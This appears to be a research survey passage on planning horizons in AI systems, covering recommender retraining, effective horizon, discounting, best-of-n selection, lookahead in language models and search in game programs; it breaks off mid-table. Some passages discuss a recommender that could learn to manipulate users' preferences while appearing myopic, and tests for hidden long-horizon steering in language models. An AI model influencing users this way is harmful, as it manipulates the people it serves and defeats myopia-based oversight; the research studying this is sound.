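Recommender systems show how ordinary data collection can produce a forecast of the distant future. Choosing items by immediate response can reduce a recommender's total reward. In an example from *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025), the category with the better immediate reward yields an expected total of 4.01, while the other yields 9.55 because half of the users stay with it far longer.

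One remedy is to keep the greedy selection and change what the score predicts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of YouTube, whose recommender in 2016 scored videos by predicted watch time over the whole session. Such a system looks myopic, since it picks one item at a time and simulates nothing. Carroll and colleagues argue in an appendix that regular retraining turns it into *policy iteration*, a standard algorithm for long-horizon reinforcement learning. The loop works like this:

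1. The operator deploys a policy that shows each user the item with the highest predicted long-term metric.
2. The operator records which items the policy showed and how the metric turned out.
3. The predictor trains on the new records. These reflect what happens when the current policy also picks the later items, so the predictor comes to forecast the result of showing an item now and following the current policy afterwards.
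4. The operator deploys a new policy that is greedy on the updated forecasts, and the loop repeats.

Policy evaluation updates the forecasts, and policy improvement acts greedily on them. To see why the new policy is at least as good as the old one, suppose the new policy picks one item for a user and the old policy picks all later items. The new policy picks the item with the best forecast, and the forecasts assume that the old policy picks everything afterwards, so the result is at least as good as using the old policy throughout. By the same reasoning, letting the new policy pick the next item as well can't make things worse, and so on until it picks all of them. If no item in any situation improves on the current policy, its value function satisfies the Bellman equation and the policy is optimal.

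The seed shows how the forecasts gain range. Suppose the first policy sells every seed and never waters a planted one, and that later policies water only when they predict a benefit. Without discounting, the forecasts develop as follows:

| Retraining round | Forecast for planting | Forecast for first watering | Forecast for second watering | New policy for a seed in hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Sell |
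| 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | Sell |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Plant |

In round 1, planting looks worthless because the current policy would let the seed die. Each round improves the policy one step earlier in the task, and the next forecast is based on the improved policy. After three rounds the system plants, even though it has only ever compared single next actions.

The argument depends on Carroll and colleagues' assumption that the forecasts have sufficiently low error. In the table, the predictor has to be right about planted seeds while the deployed policy sells every seed. That policy's records would contain no planted seeds, so it could keep selling indefinitely. The operator needs either some exploration or older data from a policy that planted. Carroll and colleagues expect accurate forecasts to be difficult in practice, and add that real users' behaviour changes over time and that real recommenders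 also filter and re-rank items to add variety. The argument shows that the loop has the structure of policy iteration, but it doesn't measure how close any working recommender comes to the optimum.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective optimisation horizon of such a recommender may be "the longest horizon present in the metrics they optimize". For session watch time, that horizon is the rest of the session, so a video that keeps someone watching tonight but puts them off returning tomorrow still gets a high score. This matters to them because some researchers recommend myopia to keep AI systems from influencing their users' preferences. A recommender that retrains on a long-term metric could learn to influence users over many steps while appearing myopic.

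Mazoure and colleagues deliberately use a similar mechanism to extend the horizon beyond the session. They use an existing recommender's records to estimate the long-term value of the state each session leaves the user in, and add that value as a bonus when the session ends. An algorithm that learns over only a few steps can then credit a recommendation with bringing the user back later. If the bonus is always zero, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning within sessions. They report results on four tasks, including a simulated HIV treatment problem with delayed rewards, and find that the method can outperform both myopic bandits and longer-horizon learners when user interactions are limited.

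### Foresight from random play

Forecasting optimal play accurately is hard, but a very crude forecast is often good enough. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) scored each action by the average total reward of an agent that takes the action and then behaves at random.

Suppose that after planting, the seed-holder flips a coin at each step to decide whether to water. The chance of completing both waterings is 1/4, so planting is worth 2.5 coins on average. That is below its true value of 10 but above the 1 coin from selling, so a greedy agent plants. If the seed needs four waterings, the chance falls to 1/16 and planting is worth 0.625, so a greedy agent sells. A little search restores the right choice, because an agent that plans both the planting and the first watering leaves only three waterings to chance,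 which makes planting worth 10/8 = 1.25.

To find out how often random play gives a good enough score, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled 155 environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen, a set of generated video games, and 33 grid worlds. All were deterministic and small enough for a program to list every state, so the researchers could calculate the random-play scores exactly. Always choosing the action with the highest score was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments, about two-thirds. In most of the others, a few steps of search were enough.

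The property was also more common in environments that PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, solved. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 95 environments, and 80 of those (84%) had the property, compared with 24 of the 60 (40%) that it didn't solve.

The *effective horizon* generalises this property. Laidlaw and colleagues define it through a simple planning procedure. At each step of the task, the procedure tries every sequence of k actions, follows each sequence with m runs of random play, and averages the total rewards. It keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. With A available actions and an episode of T steps, the procedure uses T²Aᵏm steps of experience in total. Since m equals A raised to the power log_A m, we can write this as T² times A to the power k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest value of

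H = k + log_A m

for which the procedure has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Trying every possible sequence would require a number of steps that grows with Aᵀ, so the procedure saves an enormous amount of experience when H is much smaller than T. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million steps to solve it, whereas the worst-case guarantee is about 10²⁵.

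The effective horizon depends on both the search depth, k, and the number of random runs needed to estimate the scores. Suppose one sequence of T actions earns a reward of 1 and every other sequence earns nothing. Choosing the action with the highest exact random-play score is still optimal, because the right first action scores slightly above zero and every other first action scores exactly zero. But random play finds the reward so rarely that detecting this difference takes about as many runs as there are sequences. The effective horizon is therefore about T, even though k is 1.

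Delayed rewards are not always difficult in this way. In another of their examples, every correct action earns 1 point, but the environment gives out all the points at the end of the episode. An agent that adds up rewards over a short window gets a total of zero until the window reaches the end. If the agent instead scores an action by playing randomly to the end of the episode and averaging the totals, each correct action still raises the average, so the effective horizon is as short as if the points arrived immediately.

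The 155 environments are easier than many real tasks. They are deterministic, and their episodes last between 10 and 200 steps, with some cut short to keep the number of states manageable. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) added randomness to the same environments by making actions "sticky", and found that always choosing the action with the highest random-play score approximately solved more than half of them. Searching two to five steps ahead solved many more. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) proved that in a small one-dimensional grid with a single goal, the values of the positions under random play never rise from one end to the other. In tasks like this, those values can show which way to move even when random play seldom reaches the goal.

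### When a shorter horizon does better

A longer scoring horizon can be a disadvantage when the agent's model of the environment is inaccurate, because the model's errors affect the agent's choice more when distant outcomes count for more.

Suppose the seed-holder can choose among 20 methods of planting. Unknown to it, each method has only a 5% chance of yielding the 10 coins, so each is worth 0.5 coins and selling for 1 coin is better. If the agent has tried each method twice, the chance that at least one of the 40 trials succeeded is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If one did, a far-sighted agent estimates that method's success rate at 50% or more and its value at 5 coins or more, so it plants. An agent with γ at 0.3 multiplies the harvest by 0.09, so it values even a method that succeeded both times at only 0.9 coins, and it sells. With 100 trials of each method, the far-sighted agent mistakenly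 plants only about 21% of the time. The short-sighted agent would still sell if one of the methods really worked.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain this as overfitting, in which a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. They distinguish two discount factors. The *evaluation* discount factor is part of the task and is used to measure how good a policy is. The *guidance* discount factor, which can be lower, is the one the agent uses to plan with its estimated model.

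Lowering the guidance factor provably reduces the number of policies that could be best. When it is 0, only one policy can be best, the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties). The data about what happens next can't mislead this agent, because it ignores them. As the guidance factor approaches 1, at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies could be best, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Which one looks best depends on the data about how actions lead to later states.

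Their bound on the resulting loss has two parts. One part is the cost of ignoring distant rewards, and it falls to zero as the guidance factor γ rises to the evaluation factor γₑ:

(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) × the largest possible reward.

The other part is the loss from relying on an inaccurate model. It rises with γ because it contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² and because more policies could be optimal when γ is larger. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples per action. With limited data, the γ that best balances the two parts can therefore be lower than γₑ.

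The bound is loose. If γₑ is 0.99 and γ is 0.9, its term for ignoring distant rewards is alone 90% of the largest possible loss. The experiments are therefore more convincing. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and set the evaluation factor to 0.99. They gave the agent between 5 and 50 short runs of random actions to estimate each problem from. The best guidance factor rose with the amount of data, but on average it remained well below 0.99 even with 50 runs.

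Search depth showed the same pattern. In a simulated task called RockSample, the agent had an accurate model but could sample only a limited number of possible futures before each decision, so searching deeper left it with less information about each branch. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Two later papers build on this result. Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* assumes the agent has an accurate model and identifies features of the rewards and the environment's dynamics that limit the loss from shallow planning. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) varies the horizon from state to state. The agent learns how quickly its model's errors accumulate around each state and plans fewer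 steps ahead where they accumulate quickly, which made learning substantially more efficient than with the comparison methods.

### How accurate does the forecast have to be?

A greedy agent only needs to rank its actions correctly, so a value function can be quite inaccurate and still lead to optimal behaviour. The undiscounted scores for the seed are 10 for planting and 1 for selling. If each forecast is off by less than 4.5, the agent still plants.

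Suppose more generally that no forecast differs from Q* by more than ε. In the worst case, the agent overrates a bad action by ε and underrates the best one by ε, so the action it picks can be worse than the best by up to 2ε. It may make such a mistake at every step. Discounting and adding up the losses gives

total loss ≤ 2ε + 2εγ + 2εγ² + … = 2ε / (1 − γ).

The limit is 20ε when γ is 0.9 and 200ε when γ is 0.99. These are worst cases, and an agent whose forecasts always rank the best action first loses nothing. But small errors in a one-step score can add up to a large loss over a long task, because the agent relies on the score at every step.

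The smaller the gap between the scores of the best and second-best actions, the more accurately the agent must estimate them. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on the effective horizon that grows as this gap narrows. Accuracy matters even with the original two-watering seed, where planting is worth 2.5 coins under random play. If the agent estimates this value from four random runs, there is a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that none reaches the harvest, in which case it will sell. With nine runs the chance is about 8%.

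A forecast can also be wrong because it assumes the wrong future behaviour. Planting is worth 10 coins if the agent then waters the seed twice, 2.5 if it waters at random and 0 if it never waters. An agent that trusts a forecast of 10 but doesn't water the seed ends up with nothing, when it could have sold the seed for a coin. The score gives the plan's value but not its instructions, so the agent still needs good scores at the later steps to carry the plan out.

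### Which horizon is short?

The term "short-horizon evaluator" is ambiguous unless we know the evaluator's scoring horizon. Two recommenders could use the same neural network architecture and the same user information, and both could score one item at a time. If one was trained to predict clicks and the other to predict watch time over the session, only the first has a short scoring horizon. The difference comes from what the training data recorded, so we can't find it by looking at how the system selects items.

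Carroll and colleagues distinguish two meanings of an H-step horizon. Either the task ends after H steps, or it continues and the agent looks H steps ahead, making a new plan at every step. In their example, an agent can either stay where it is and earn 1 per step, or leave for a larger one-off reward and earn nothing afterwards. If the task ends after ten steps, the best policy is to stay for nine and leave on the last. If the task continues and the agent looks ten steps ahead, it always plans to stay first and leave at the end of the plan, but it replans at every step and so keeps postponing its departure forever. If it looks only one step ahead, it leaves immediately.

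## How much foresight can the generator supply on its own?

A system whose evaluator counts only immediate coins can still carry out a long plan if its generator proposes the right steps often enough and the scoring doesn't filter them out. Whether the plan survives depends on how heavily the system weights the scores, how many candidates it compares, and how much of the plan each candidate contains.

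### Selection as reweighting

Let μ(a) be the chance that the generator proposes action a, and let s(a) be the evaluator's score for it. In a simple model of selection, the chance that the system takes a is proportional to

μ(a) × exp(w × s(a)),

where the weight w sets how much the scores matter. When w is 0, the system acts on the generator's proposals as they come. As w grows, the best-scoring of those proposals takes over.

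Suppose the generator proposes planting the seed 60% of the time and selling it 40% of the time. If the evaluator is indifferent, the system plants 60% of the time. If the evaluator counts immediate coins and w is 2, it multiplies the weight on selling by e², or about 7.4, and leaves the weight on planting unchanged. The chance of planting falls to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 7.4), or about 17%. Planting would still be more likely than selling only if the generator proposed it more than 88% of the time.

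Many systems use a simpler rule called *best-of-n*, which draws n proposals and takes the one with the highest score. With the same evaluator and n = 4, the system plants only if all four proposals are to plant, which happens with probability 0.6⁴, or about 13%. With an evaluator that forecasts the harvest, the system plants unless all four proposals are to sell, so it plants 97% of the time.

Best-of-n can make a rare proposal at most n times more likely, because that is the most that drawing n times can raise its chance of turning up. There is also a limit on how far the rule can move the whole distribution. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*, which takes the logarithm of how much more likely selection made each action and averages it over the actions the system ends up taking. For best-of-n it is at most

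ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To see why, let u be the fraction of the generator's proposals that score below a given proposal. If there are no ties, a single proposal is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which selection multiplies the chance of a proposal at that rank. The average of ln u under this density is −1/n, so the divergence, which is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹), is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Ties reduce the divergence. For n = 4 the limit is 0.64, but the divergence is 0.48 in the seed example, which has only two possible scores.

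The limit on divergence grows slowly with the number of proposals, reaching only 5.9 for a thousand. If the generator proposes a plan with probability p, making that plan certain requires a divergence of ln(1/p). For a 20-step plan where the generator has a one-half chance of choosing each step correctly, p is about one in a million and the required divergence is 13.9. Even a perfect evaluator will rarely find such a plan among a thousand proposals.

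### Proposing steps and proposing plans

Once the seed is planted, the immediate-coin evaluator has no effect on the first watering. Watering and not watering both earn 0 coins at that step, so their scores tie and the choice depends on the generator's tendencies. The second watering scores higher than not watering because it earns the 10 coins. If the plant needed 20 waterings, the scores would tie for the first 19.

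A short-sighted evaluator mostly harms plans whose first step makes things worse. If the generator reliably continues what it has started, a plan that gets past that step can run for a long time without high scores from the evaluator.

The generator could also propose the whole plan at once. Suppose it waters a planted seed with a 90% chance at each step, and that it writes complete plans with the same habits. The chances are then:

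| Proposals | Selection | Chance of planting | Chance of a harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | None | 60% | 49% |
| Single steps | Immediate coins, w = 2 | 17% | 15% |
| Single steps | Immediate coins, best of 4 | 13% | 12% |
| Whole plans | Coins from the plan's first step, best of 4 | 13% | 10% |
| Whole plans | Coins from the whole plan, best of 4 | 93% | 93% |

Generating whole plans helps only if the score covers the whole plan. In the last row, one complete plan among the four is enough, because its 10 coins beat every alternative. In the row above, the generator has written out the harvest, but the score doesn't include it.

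Longer plans are harder to propose in full. If a generator has an independent 90% chance of getting each step right, it produces a complete 20-step plan only 12% of the time, and four attempts produce at least one complete plan 40% of the time. At 99% per step, a single attempt succeeds 82% of the time. A system that commits to a whole plan also can't use what it learns along the way, so it may keep watering a plant that has died.

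### Why a next-token predictor prepares for later tokens

The 60% might arise because the generator works out that planting leads to a harvest, or because it has picked up the habit of planting without representing the harvest at all. The difference matters most for language models, which often serve as generators and first learn by predicting the next token of existing text. Each prediction has its own loss, so this training looks myopic.

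The generator is less myopic than it looks. Most language models are transformers, which compute internal vectors, called hidden states, at every position in the text. The computation at each position can use the hidden states at earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of the prediction losses over all tokens, so an error in predicting the twentieth token also changes the computation at the fifth position, if the prediction used the hidden states there. The optimisation horizon is therefore one step if each predicted token counts as an action, but it runs to the end of the text if the internal computation counts as the action.

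*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways a hidden state could come to hold information about later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model computes information to help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. In the *breadcrumbs* explanation, the information most useful for predicting the next token also happens to be useful later. To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues trained models with gradients blocked from the loss at each position to the hidden states at earlier positions. These myopic models can still read their earlier hidden states, but training never rewards them for preparing information for later tokens. The difference in prediction performance between these models and normally trained ones measures how much pre-caching helps.

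The researchers first built a task that calls for preparation. At each position the model receives a random number x. Usually it only has to repeat x, but with probability p it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small two-layer transformer does well if it computes each sine as the number arrives and adds the results later, which is much easier than computing ten sines at once.

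With ordinary training, the model's error (adjusted for how often the sums come up) was between 0.003 and 0.096. With myopic training it was between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error from always answering zero. The sines could also be read from the ordinarily trained model's hidden states one layer in. The model prepared them even when p was 0.01, which gives each sine a 90% chance of never being needed.

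The difference was much smaller on natural text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on passages of 64 tokens. The loss, the average of −ln of the probability given to the correct token, was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability on average. A model that could not look at earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the reduction in loss that comes from seeing them.

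They also estimated how much next-token accuracy the ordinary model loses by preparing for later tokens. They trained a new model to predict only the next token, using the ordinary model's hidden states for earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

Pre-caching became more valuable with size in models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues call its value non-negligible in the largest. But these models had ordinary training before the myopic training, so some of the measured value may come from their having to unlearn a reliance on preparation.

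### A larger gap, and an argument for breadcrumbs

A follow-up, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026), found a much larger effect in much smaller language models trained on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, so on average the myopic models gave the correct token less than half the probability that the ordinary models did.

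This result fits badly with the idea that pre-caching hardly matters in small models, but the two studies used different data and different kinds of myopic training. Wu and colleagues let later losses adjust the weights that a position uses to read from earlier hidden states. Rofin and colleagues blocked that signal too, so their models had less training in how to use earlier states. Some of the larger gap may therefore come from poorer reading of those states, and not just from a lack of pre-caching.

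Parts of speech and grammatical relations were about as easy to recover from the myopic models as from the ordinary ones, but pre-caching contributed to a less local feature, which tracked a token's position in the original story.

Rofin and colleagues identified a third way a hidden state can acquire information that isn't needed to predict the next token. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation learned for its usefulness at one position will also run at others. They call this *circuit sharing*, and it can look like foresight even though no later loss rewarded the computation at those other positions.

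They measured all three influences in a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, but the network represented them anyway, though less accurately than the others. For these irrelevant squares, the direct influence of the next-move loss was indistinguishable from zero. The 95% interval was 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching and 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing. So the network kept track of what it would need later, apparently more because of circuit sharing than pre-caching. The games were random, so they contained no strategy for it to learn.

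Looking ahead is more useful for a chess network, because the best move depends on the replies to it. Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that such a network's internal state also contains information about later moves. Rofin and colleagues compare this result with the decoding of future tokens from language models. But decoding a future move from a network doesn't by itself explain how the information got there.

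Rofin and colleagues studied this question in the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's language model Gemma 2. They removed one learned feature at a time from a hidden state and compared the effect on the next-token prediction with the effect on all later predictions. Separately, they fitted a linear predictor to guess tokens up to five places further on from the same hidden states.

At every distance, this predictor tended to rely less on the features that mainly affect later tokens than on the others. If the future were readable because of preparation, the predictor should have done the opposite. Rofin and colleagues regard this result as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. However, it is an average over ordinary text, most of which doesn't require the writer to settle on a later word in advance.

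### Planned rhymes

Rhyming verse does require foresight. In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the change affected the middle of the line as well as the end. When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the corresponding word 70% of the time.

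Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model that outsiders can't examine. They used a simpler method to test 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. To move a couplet from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", for example, they averaged a model's hidden states at the end of many lines of each kind and took the difference between the two averages. They added a multiple of this difference to the hidden state at one position, the end of the first line, and let the model write the second line.

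In most models, the second line then rhymed with the new sound about as often as it had with the original. The exceptions were among the models that rhymed worst to begin with.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the models set up the rhyme in the middle of the line. They took second lines that the models had written without intervention, deleted the first line and the last word, and had the model complete the rest. One such fragment, "And stood for years, enduring every", doesn't indicate that the next word should rhyme with "brick". All the models still supplied a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the researchers had changed the rhyme beforehand, the middle of the line usually led to the new sound about as well.

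Choosing between "a" and "an" in English also requires looking a short way ahead. Maar and colleagues asked models questions whose answers were nouns, and altered the hidden state at the end of the question to favour a different noun. When the original noun began with a vowel and the new one with a consonant, "an" became less common and "a" more common. The article changed before the noun appeared, and this held in all 23 models.

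In the original finding, Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan was located at the line break, but among the open models only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B responded strongly to a change there. The others responded to a change at the last word of the first line. This is weaker evidence of a stored plan, because the intervention may only change the sound that the model later uses to produce a rhyme. This objection doesn't apply to the test with deleted words, because that test also worked on unaltered lines.

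*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports more limited lookahead in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. It defines planning as having an internal representation that both causes a later word and shapes the words leading up to it. The models that met this standard had features for a word such as "accountant" that caused them to write "an" first. Planning improved with size, and models with 4 to 8 billion parameters had only the beginnings of the mechanism. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

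An earlier version of the work, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, reports that pushing a model towards a chosen word could elicit more planning. That may explain part of the difference from the results of Maar and colleagues, whose interventions also supply the goal. A model may be able to write towards a goal that someone else has inserted even if it rarely sets one for itself.

There are hints that language models can plan further ahead than a line of verse. Maar and colleagues cite earlier findings that models nudged towards a wrong answer often write a chain of reasoning that leads up to it. This reasoning can be much longer than a line of verse, but the nudge had already given the model the answer to aim for.

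### Looking ahead without steering

None of these models had to accept a worse prediction to plan a rhyme. In a couplet, the word that best fits the middle of the line is one that leads to a rhyme, because people write couplets that way. The model looks ahead to predict the current word well, so planning a rhyme doesn't count as long-horizon behaviour.

janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, separates three claims about next-token training that are easy to run together. It rewards thinking about the future when that improves the present prediction. It can also sacrifice some accuracy on the present token for better accuracy later, because losses reach back through attention. But it doesn't reward a model for predicting tokens that would make the rest of the text easier to predict. janus calls a system *consequence-blind* if it chooses without regard to the effects of its choice.

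The last claim holds because the training text already exists. Suppose the next word is "yes" or "no" with equal probability. After "yes" the following word is always the same, and after "no" it is any of eight words with equal probability. If a model shifted its prediction to 90% "yes" to make the second word easier to predict, its average loss on the first word would rise from 0.69 to 1.20. Its loss on the second word would stay at 1.04, because "no" still appears in half of the training texts. The shift would make the text more predictable only if the model were generating it.

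In a comment on janus's post, Caspar Oesterheld used a toy model to show that some of the three claims can hold while others fail. One component reads an input x and passes a summary to two predictors. The first predicts z₁ from the summary, and the second predicts z₂ from the summary and the true z₁. Training will push the first predictor to work out z₂ if that helps it predict z₁. Both predictors use the summary, so if the component that writes it has limited capacity, that component may give up some accuracy on z₁ to improve accuracy on z₂. But training doesn't push any part of the system to choose a z₁ that makes z₂ easy to predict.

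Oesterheld's example uses the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Let z₁ be the tenth number, 55, and z₂ the eleventh, 89, and suppose that the z₂ predictor is too weak to compute 89 from scratch. The z₁ predictor could help by outputting 55.0000000000034, which encodes the ninth number, 34, in the decimals. Training won't produce this behaviour, because the z₂ predictor receives the true 55 instead of the z₁ predictor's output, and the extra decimals make the prediction of z₁ slightly worse.

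Whether a model sacrifices accuracy on the present token also depends on its capacity, as other commenters pointed out. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so the loss on the whole text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. A model that gets every next-token probability right therefore has the lowest possible total loss. Only a model that can't compute everything it needs has to choose between present and future accuracy. Wu and colleagues' figure of 0.02 suggests that this trade-off is very small in GPT-2.

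janus and colleagues had run a similar comparison on models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Myopic training cost almost nothing at the smallest size and more as the models grew, in line with the later results. janus published no figures and warned readers not to treat the experiments as strong evidence.

### Tests for steering

The argument for consequence-blindness weakens once a model trains on text it helped write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes a whole answer and the reward depends on all of it, so training can reinforce an early token because of the text that follows.

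An early experiment tested for signs of this in OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which had this kind of training. More than 1,000 prompts each asked the model to choose at random between a harmless statement and an offensive or false one. The statements were labelled with neutral tokens such as "A" and "B". The base GPT-3 models chose the two labels about equally often on average, but three of the four InstructGPT models favoured the label of the harmless statement. The experimenters first took this to mean that the models were anticipating the words they would have to write after the label.

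They later withdrew that interpretation. The prompt printed each label next to its statement, so a model could have avoided "A" only because it appeared beside offensive words. They proposed comparing prompts that require the model to repeat the chosen statement with prompts that require only the label. If the model avoids the offensive option more strongly when it has to repeat the statement, proximity is a less likely explanation.

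Critics doubted that even this would settle the matter. If a prompt describes an assistant that never says anything offensive, a good next-token predictor will avoid "A" because such an assistant would avoid it. Feedback training might produce the same behaviour by changing which kind of speaker the model expects to predict. The experimenters replied that if a model trained on whole answers avoided "A" without such a prompt, it would more likely be because the model was weighing later tokens. The model would choose the same label under either explanation, so telling them apart would probably require looking inside it.

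*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* (2023) proposes a game in which giving up reward matters more directly. The system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past and future selves. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it at the next step, so a consequence-blind system should never cooperate. The test was designed for learning algorithms, and a language model trained only to predict text must somehow be told its goal. The prompt could state the goal, but the result might then depend heavily on the wording. The preferred method is to fine-tune the model in the game on immediate rewards alone. If it still cooperated, that would be fairly strong evidence that something was wrong with the model.

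### Foresight copied from people

A commenter on the proposal raised what may be the most basic difficulty, that a language model might cooperate in the game because it is imitating a person who would.

Human text is full of actions people took for the sake of distant results. Suppose a model learns from gardeners' diaries in which 60% of the people with a seed planted it. To predict the diaries well, it must give "planted it" a probability of 60%. The gardeners may have compared a coin now with ten coins later, but the model only has to predict what they decided. If it then serves as a generator, it will propose planting just as often, whether or not it has any goal involving the harvest. Similarly, janus argues that a consequence-blind model that predicts power-seeking people will produce actions that seek power for the people it simulates.

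A model with this kind of foresight can pass the test of changing the payoff. If the price of the harvest falls to zero, the gardeners in the diaries sell their seeds, and a model that has learned to predict them will propose selling. Its behaviour then responds to a distant outcome just as a planner's would. A more informative test would use a situation far from anything in the training data, where the model has no one to copy. The game proposal suggests a carefully chosen invented language as one way to create such a situation.

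Even there, a positive result would have more than one explanation. A model that predicts many gardeners may learn to plan as they do, like the agent that learns to predict its overseer's verdicts on many kinds of seed, and it could then plan for a plant that appears in none of the diaries. Or it may learn only the habit of watering twice. In that case it will stop too early when a plant needs three waterings, and an evaluator that counts immediate coins won't correct it.

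## Which component sets planning depth in working systems?

An agent might plant a seed because its generator tends to propose planting, because its evaluator predicts the harvest, or because its search looks far enough ahead to reach the harvest. To find out which of these matters in a working system, researchers can hold two components fixed, vary the third, and check whether the agent still makes choices whose benefits come late. Few published comparisons isolate one component this cleanly.

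### Why removing one part can mislead

Suppose the seed-holder searches three steps ahead and also has an accurate forecast of value. If we cut the search to one step, it still plants the seed, because the forecast includes the harvest. If we restore the search and count only immediate coins instead of using the forecast, it still plants, because the search reaches the harvest. From either test alone, we might conclude that the part we removed contributed nothing, but the agent sells the seed if we remove both. A thorough experiment therefore has to remove the parts together as well as separately.

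Training also makes it harder to tell which component sets planning depth, because a generator that learned by imitating the results of a search keeps some of the benefit after the search is switched off. Deeper search usually takes more computation too, so an agent may do better because it gets more model calls rather than because it looks further ahead.

### What search added to game-playing programs

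DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), used one neural network as both generator and evaluator. The network gave a probability for each move and a forecast of who would win. The program then ran a Monte Carlo tree search, repeatedly following a line of play through a tree of possible positions. It favoured moves that had a high probability, had led to good forecasts, or had rarely been tried. At each new position, it used the network's forecast to update the average for every move along the way. It then played the move it had explored most.

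The program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but its network alone was rated 3,055. This gap is very large, since a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games. Still, the network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat a professional player in 2015, which used search and was rated 3,144.

This comparison changed more than search depth. Without search, the program played the move to which the network gave the highest probability, so the evaluator had no part in the choice. A one-step search using the evaluator's forecasts would have separated the effect of depth from the effect of using the evaluator. Training had also pushed the network's move probabilities towards the moves that search preferred, so its rating of 3,055 doesn't measure how strong it would have been if the program had never searched, even in training.

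*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick et al., 2021) varied whether MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learns its own model of the environment, used planning to collect training data, to compute training targets or to act in the final test. Planning helped most during learning. Shallow search performed as well as more complex methods except on the tasks that required the most reasoning, and planning alone was not enough for the agent to generalise well.

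Search can also contribute through training, even if the final program doesn't use it. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues had the chess engine Stockfish, which uses search, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million games. They trained a network with 270 million parameters on about 15 billion of these estimates. The network played the move with the highest predicted value and reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess.

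The network's predictions reflected consequences many moves away because Stockfish had searched for them when it produced the training data. Nobody programmed the network to simulate moves itself, although it may compute some likely continuations internally, as another chess network appears to do. When several moves seemed certain to win, their scores were almost equal, and the program could play aimlessly instead of finishing the game. The researchers used Stockfish to choose the move in some of these positions.

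### Lengthening the search and nothing else

*Learning What to Remember* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clean test of search depth, using language agents that can't store everything they have seen and must choose which memories to keep. If an agent discards a memory and needs it later, it can recover it only after a delay and at a cost.

The researchers built small versions of the problem, with six memories, nine steps and room for three memories at a time, so that they could calculate the best possible result. These tests used no language model. An exact planner searched every permitted choice to maximise the total reward over the next one, two, four or all nine steps, carried out its first choice, then planned again. Only search depth varied; the reward, the available choices and the information available to the planner about the environment stayed the same.

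The table shows how far each method fell short of the best possible total reward, as a percentage of the size of that reward, averaged over 40 test problems.

| Method | Same memories always useful | Useful memories change | Useful memories change and recovery costs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan one step | 0% | 31.5% | 19.3% |
| Plan two steps | 0% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Plan four steps | 0% | 12.3% | 5.9% |
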